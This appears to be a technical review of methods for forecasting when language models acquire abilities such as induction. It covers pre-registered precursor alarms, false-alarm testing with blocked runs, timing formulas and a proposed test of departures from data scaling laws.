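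NeuNeu also chose correctly between competing model configurations 76.6% of the time, and its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the true scores. Its weakest result was on BoolQ, where its error was 5.3 points, against 7.0 for always predicting the task's average score. A low average error does not show that NeuNeu can predict sudden jumps, since a forecaster can achieve one by predicting slow changes correctly and missing the few jumps.

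### What the studies varied

| Study | What varied | Signal | Longest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Model size, training text and stage of training | Score against loss | No forecast |
| Hu and colleagues | Model size, with data in proportion | Very low success rates | 2.6 times the compute |
| Wu and Lo | Compute, across public models | Opposite trends on easy and hard questions | About 2.5 times the compute |
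| Snell and colleagues | Stage of one run, then larger models | Response to fine-tuning | 4.3 times the compute |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model size and, separately, the mix of training data | Clusters across seeds | No forecast |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Stage of training | Past scores and token probabilities | 5 times the tokens |

None of these studies compares finished runs on increasing amounts of the same text. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they changed the proportion of useful examples, which may not have the same effect as enlarging the whole dataset. NeuNeu forecasts scores from 20% of the way through a run to its end, a fivefold increase in training, but the falling learning rate also affects those scores.

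Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting a skill from how often it is useful in the training text. This method suits factual recall, because a forecaster can count the mentions of a fact. If a fact appears once in every 500 million tokens and a model needs about 100 mentions to learn it, the model should recall it after about 50 billion tokens. The forecaster could estimate how many mentions a model needs from facts that similar models already recall. Counting is much harder for a skill such as arithmetic, because a text search cannot easily find every passage that helps to teach it.

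## Forecasts scored in advance: lead, false alarms and blind tests

A warning sign is most convincing when researchers fix the rule in advance, apply it to new training runs and count the errors. Howe did this in 2026 for one simple ability in small language models. An internal precursor and the training loss were equally good at predicting the order in which the models would acquire the ability, but the precursor gave about 20 times as much warning. With a few changes, the same procedure could test departures from a data scaling law as a warning sign.

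### What a fair test requires

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that most evidence for early warnings comes from hindsight. Researchers usually analyze a finished model, identify the mechanism behind an ability, and then look for that mechanism in copies saved earlier in training. For example, they have found that the mechanism for recalling facts forms during a plateau in a model's factual knowledge, before performance improves. Such results show the order of events in runs where the ability appeared, but not how often the mechanism forms without the ability following.

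Howe's procedure is designed to measure both:

1. Define the event as an absolute level of performance. Howe first tried half of each run's own maximum, but a single outlier late in training was enough to move the event.
2. Choose the alarm threshold using one set of runs, then freeze it. The rule may raise one alarm per run.
3. Include blocked runs, which are built so that the ability cannot form. At most 5% of them may raise an alarm, and there must be at least five in every set of runs used for fitting or testing.
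4. Record the lead. An alarm after the event has a lead of zero, and an event with no alarm is a miss.
5. Forecast an interval instead of a single time, and check how often the event falls inside it.
6. Apply the frozen rule once to new runs, preferably with different training settings.

Five blocked runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If none of them raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 blocked runs without an alarm.

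Howe uses split-conformal calibration to set the intervals. The forecaster applies the rule to some calibration runs, records how far off each forecast was, and makes the interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the interval has to cover the largest of the 15 errors. The method works for any shape of error distribution, but it is reliable only if new runs resemble the calibration runs.

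### Induction and its precursor

Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, a model with induction predicts "B".

Two attention heads usually work together to do this. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. A previous-token head in an early layer records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer uses these records to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and copies it. Because the induction head needs these records, a forecaster can treat the previous-token head as its precursor.

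Experimental evidence supports this dependence. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built information about previous tokens directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Few other abilities have a precursor this well understood.

### The same ranking with less warning

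Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and some passages repeated. The models differed only in their random seeds. The event to be forecast was a copying advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated sequences in two consecutive measurements. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's average attention to the preceding token (its previous-token score) reached 0.10.

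There were also 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repeated passages, so learning induction would not have helped the models. The other five used one-layer models, which cannot form the two-step mechanism.

The table gives these results and those of later tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the alarms came in the same order as the events.

| Setup | Alarm rule | Rank correlation | Median lead in steps | False alarms in blocked runs |
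|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 runs | Previous-token score | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Original, 30 runs | Loss threshold | 0.977 | 50 | Not reported |
| Wider model, less repetition, 10 runs | Previous-token score | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New language, 10 runs | Previous-token score | 0.952 | 988 | 0 of 3 |
| Trap language, 10 runs | Previous-token score | Not reported | Not reported | 10 of 10 |
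| Trap language, 10 runs | Previous-token score and early copying | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

Howe chose the loss threshold, 2.077 nats, with hindsight, which favored the loss rule. The rule ranked the runs well because the loss drops when a model acquires induction. It therefore detected the event as it was happening, and in the worst case 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, and reports the tie as a failed prediction. The procedure now requires both the correlation and the lead.

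The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Without the precursor, a forecast would need an interval about 1,750 steps wide to cover every run. Howe's interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the models acquired induction within it in all 15 runs not used for calibration. At 300 steps, it was about a sixth as wide as the full range. However, the variation between seeds was modest and only just exceeded the minimum Howe had set beforehand.

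The 50-step lead is discouraging for the conjecture because it is less than 1% of the time the models took to acquire induction. But a fixed loss threshold is different from a departure from a fitted curve, which might appear at the start of the drop, before the loss reaches the threshold. Howe has released the runs, so someone could fit a curve to the early losses and measure how soon a departure appears. This would still test the conjecture only within single runs, not across dataset sizes.

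### Blind tests

The frozen rule passed two blind tests. In one, Howe made the model wider and reduced the share of repeated text, and all ten events fell inside the predicted interval. In the other, a new artificial language replaced the original, and nine of the ten events fell inside the interval. Both results are consistent with the 90% target, although ten runs are too few to distinguish 90% coverage from, for example, 75%.

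Howe then looked for settings that would break the rule. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, the amount of text processed per step, made it 2.35 times as long. A fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed in both cases. Across 80 runs with different settings, however, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the event, which suggested a proportional rule:

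event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time before testing it at a new learning rate. All five events fell within it, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time.

The proportional rule works in more settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval is about 1,375 steps wide, almost as wide as the range of steps at which the event occurred in the original 30 runs. The length of the warning also varied more than you would expect from the 84% figure. In the 80 runs, the alarm came 74% to 90% of the way to the event, which left 10% to 26% of the time as warning.

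### The trap language

In the original language, a previous-token head did little to help a model unless passages repeated, so the blocked runs were an easy test for false alarms. Howe made the test harder with a trap language, in which attending to the previous token helped the model even without repetition. This precursor then formed in all ten blocked runs, giving a false alarm each time.

The fix was to require both the previous-token score and a slight copying advantage as signals in the same measurement. Neither was reliable alone, since early copying also raised temporary false alarms in two of the ten runs that later acquired induction. Together they produced no false alarms and ranked the ten events perfectly.

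The repaired rule gave no false alarms in the study's 33 blocked runs. This is strong evidence that it improves on the original rule, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% would also fit this result. In the trap language, most of the timing information presumably came from the early copying, because the precursor forms there for other reasons. If so, the forecast depends partly on measuring the ability itself before it is fully formed, as PassUntil does for very low success rates.

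Departures in loss are more prone to this problem than previous-token heads are, because many different skills can lower the loss. A fair test therefore needs training text that produces a departure without teaching the task.

### Forecasting grokking within a run

Howe developed the procedure on 466 runs from grokking experiments, in which networks learned to do modular arithmetic or recognize handwritten digits. According to Howe, Notsawo and colleagues had already used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network would grok, and Hennick and Corlouer had proposed warning signs based on internal representations but had not reported lead times or false-alarm rates.

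On new seeds with familiar settings, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before generalization. It raised no false alarms on the blocked runs. Howe then tested it on runs whose training had been altered to change when they grokked. The lead collapsed because the alterations disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms.

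When the mechanism was known, Howe could recover much of the lead by adding a condition on the size of the network's parameters, which gave a lead of 12,400 steps. The condition came from earlier research and was not fitted to these runs. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digit recognition, or vice versa.

Two failures show why blocked runs matter. In one set of arithmetic experiments, no rule met the 5% cap because the blocked networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before they generalized. Elsewhere, a measure with an apparent lead of 34,200 steps failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training, not that generalization was approaching. A departure from a scaling law could mislead in the same way if the runs that improve also use a different training recipe.

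### Public models and other predictions of timing

Howe also examined saved copies of public models. In Pythia, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when copying was almost absent. The models had acquired induction by the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion tokens. This precursor also came first in two generations of OLMo models. In the newer generation, the precursor had formed by 1 billion tokens and induction had appeared by 21 billion. No copy was saved in between, so the lead could be any factor up to 21.

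All five Pythia suites that Howe tested acquired induction between the same two saved copies. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, offer an explanation. They fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that model size had no significant effect. The number of training steps needed was

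U = 574,000 / (S^0.37 × C^0.62)

where S is the number of text sequences per step and C is the number of tokens in each. Multiplying by S × C gives the number of tokens. Doubling S reduces the steps by 23% but increases the tokens by 55%, so the amount of data at which induction appears depends on how a developer organizes training as well as on the text.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts include S × C, which varied enormously between models. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance, though some of those models probably shared their settings with models in the fit. For Pythia's settings the formula gives 0.82 billion tokens, yet Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion. Aoyama and colleagues also left out OLMo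 because they thought its earliest saved copy, at 4 billion tokens, probably came too late to capture the change. Howe, however, places the change in the older OLMo model between 8 and 12 billion tokens. Different definitions of the event may explain part of the disagreement.

Aoyama and colleagues worked independently of Howe, who uses their formula as a baseline. The formula gives the same forecast for every seed, so it can't predict the differences between Howe's 30 runs. But its forecast requires no measurement of the model and is available before training starts, so any warning sign should have to improve on it.

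They also tested whether induction forms at all, using 60 models trained on text with controlled repetition. Whether it formed depended on how often a token had already appeared in the context and how reliably the same token followed it again. According to their fitted boundary, induction needs the same continuation about 37% of the time when 10% of tokens have appeared before, and 89% of the time when only 1% have.

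### A second preprint on the precursor

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, compares the formation of a mechanism to that of a crystal, in which several parts have to come together at once. Dong measured when the previous-token and induction heads formed in five Pythia models and found that the induction head took about 1.24 times as long. Dong then fixed this ratio and used it to predict the timing in six other models. All six predictions were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was also 1.24.

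Dong's result is close to Howe's 1.19. The two appear to have worked separately, since Howe does not cite Dong and Dong's review of related work does not mention Howe. But their evidence overlaps, because both used the same precursor and the same public model families.

The six test models also provide only a weak test. Five were Pythia models trained on text with duplicates removed, and the sixth was the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. All used the same batch and context sizes as the models in the fit. If the Pythia models acquire induction at nearly the same step, predicting that step every time could work well. Dong compared the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, which had a median error of 42.5%, but did not report the error of a constant guess. An error of 5% is also much smaller than the spacing between the saved copies, so it depends on how Dong interpolated between them.

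Dong's experiments on the training mixture are more relevant to the effect of additional data. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. Induction formed in none of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% or less of the mixture, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, processing eight times as much text per step made no difference. In such a case, more of the same data would bring no gain, regardless of the loss curve's shape.

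The order of the data also mattered. After 3,600 steps on ordinary text, switching to a mixture rich in repetition no longer produced induction, at least within 4,400 steps, although the validation loss had fallen smoothly. These runs processed far less text per step than normal training, so the percentages probably don't apply to large models.

### How far the evidence goes

Howe's and Dong's studies are both single-author preprints. Howe recorded predictions in a public code repository before running the experiments, which is better than no record but isn't independent oversight. The language-model forecasts cover only one ability, and the models trained for the purpose had only two layers. Models this small make the work easy to repeat, since Howe used a single consumer graphics card.

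Most importantly for the conjecture, Howe's method works only if the forecaster already knows the precursor, whereas someone who monitors the loss for departures hopes to forecast gains without that knowledge. The warning was also short. The alarm came 84% of the way to the event, which means the event occurred at 1.19 times the data used by then. That lead is longer than in the addition experiment, where extrapolation succeeded only after the break, but far shorter than in fine-tuning forecasts, where it was a factor of up to 4.3 in compute.

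### A direct test on dataset size

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have scored departures from a data scaling law as forecasts of specific abilities. Records of public models are a poor substitute for such a test. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalyzes four series from three open model families and finds that model size, training recipe, checkpoints and evaluation all vary together. It recommends experiments that isolate one change, control the structure of the task and repeat training with several random seeds.

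The table adapts Howe's procedure to dataset size.

| Part of the test | Howe | Dataset-size version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Steps within one run | Finished runs on different amounts of data |
| Signal | Previous-token score | Departure in average loss and, separately, in loss on tokens that depend on the task |
| Event | Copying advantage of 2 nats, measured twice | Task score above a fixed level at two consecutive dataset sizes |
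| Blocked runs | No repeated text, or only one layer | Text that teaches the task replaced with other text |
| Trap | Precursor useful for something else | Text that teaches part of the task but not the rest |
| Lead | Steps from alarm to event | Dataset size at the event divided by dataset size at the alarm |
| Baseline | Loss threshold | Extrapolation of the task's own loss |

For a test on addition, the main corpus would include sums of all lengths. The blocked corpus would have no arithmetic, and the trap corpus would have plenty of single-digit sums but none with more digits. Filtering at this scale is feasible. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that did not acquire the targeted knowledge.

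Each corpus needs its own fitted curve. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same loss have similar abilities only if their training data has the same composition. Comparing the blocked corpus with a curve fitted to the main corpus could therefore create a departure unrelated to progress toward the ability.

Blocked corpora also help control for ordinary causes of a departure, such as a badly chosen learning rate. If the learning rate caused the departures, they would appear in the blocked runs too, and the experimenter would count them as false alarms.

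The baseline is a forecast from the task's own loss. If this loss follows a floor F plus B/D^β, it reaches a required level ε at

D = (B / (ε − F))^(1/β)

With F = 0.5, B = 2.0, β = 0.3 and D in billions of tokens, the loss reaches 1.2 at about 33 billion tokens. Raising the floor F to 0.6 moves that point to 55 billion. The baseline is therefore imprecise, but the alarm is useful only if it does better than the baseline. A method such as the one in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which learns from past runs and predicts a range of scores, would be a harder comparison.

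The spacing of the dataset sizes determines which leads the test can detect. If the dataset doubles each time, the test will usually miss a lead of a factor of 1.19, because the alarm and the event will first appear at the same size. Increasing the data by 10% at a time would reveal this lead but would take 30 sizes to go from 1 billion to 16 billion tokens. Doubling is enough if only leads of a factor of two or more would be useful.

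A large developer has enough compute to run the test. Suppose it trained a 1-billion-parameter model on seven dataset sizes from 0.25 to 16 billion tokens, with three seeds at each size. Across 59 blocked corpora and 59 matching ones that include the relevant text, the training runs would process about 11 trillion tokens and use roughly 0.2% of the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. With three seeds, the experimenter could detect only large departures in the average loss, so the loss on task-specific tokens is the more realistic signal. Before scoring, the experimenter would freeze the rule and apply it once to tasks and corpora not used to choose it.

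### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate signal can give more false alarms than correct ones if few tasks are about to improve. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks will improve with more data, and a signal flags seven of them but also flags nine of the other 90.

| | Improves | Does not improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| No alarm | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

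Only seven of the 16 alarms (44%) are right. The signal is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of improvement from 10% to 44%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 4%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, 88% of alarms would be right if half of the tasks were going to improve, but only 7% if one in 100 were. Testing the signal only on tasks that are likely to improve will therefore overstate how reliable its alarms are on tasks that are less likely to.

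Whether 44% is good enough depends on how much harm each type of error does. Barez and colleagues report that Biderman and colleagues argued that misses matter more when forecasting whether a model will memorize a particular passage. A miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A developer deciding whether to buy expensive data might worry more about false alarms.

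The example also assumes a separate signal for each task. The average loss has only one residual at each dataset size, so an alarm based on it applies to all 100 tasks at once. A forecaster could take the alarm as a sign that some task will improve but couldn't tell which one.

Finally, the signal has to add information that plain extrapolation doesn't provide. Suppose extrapolation picks out eight tasks, six of which improve, and four of the remaining 92 also improve. If six of the signal's seven correct alarms were for tasks that extrapolation had already picked out, the signal adds only one correct forecast. If eight of its nine false alarms were also among the 92, only one of its nine new alarms is correct. That is better than the 4% base rate for those tasks, but far below the signal's overall rate of seven in 16.
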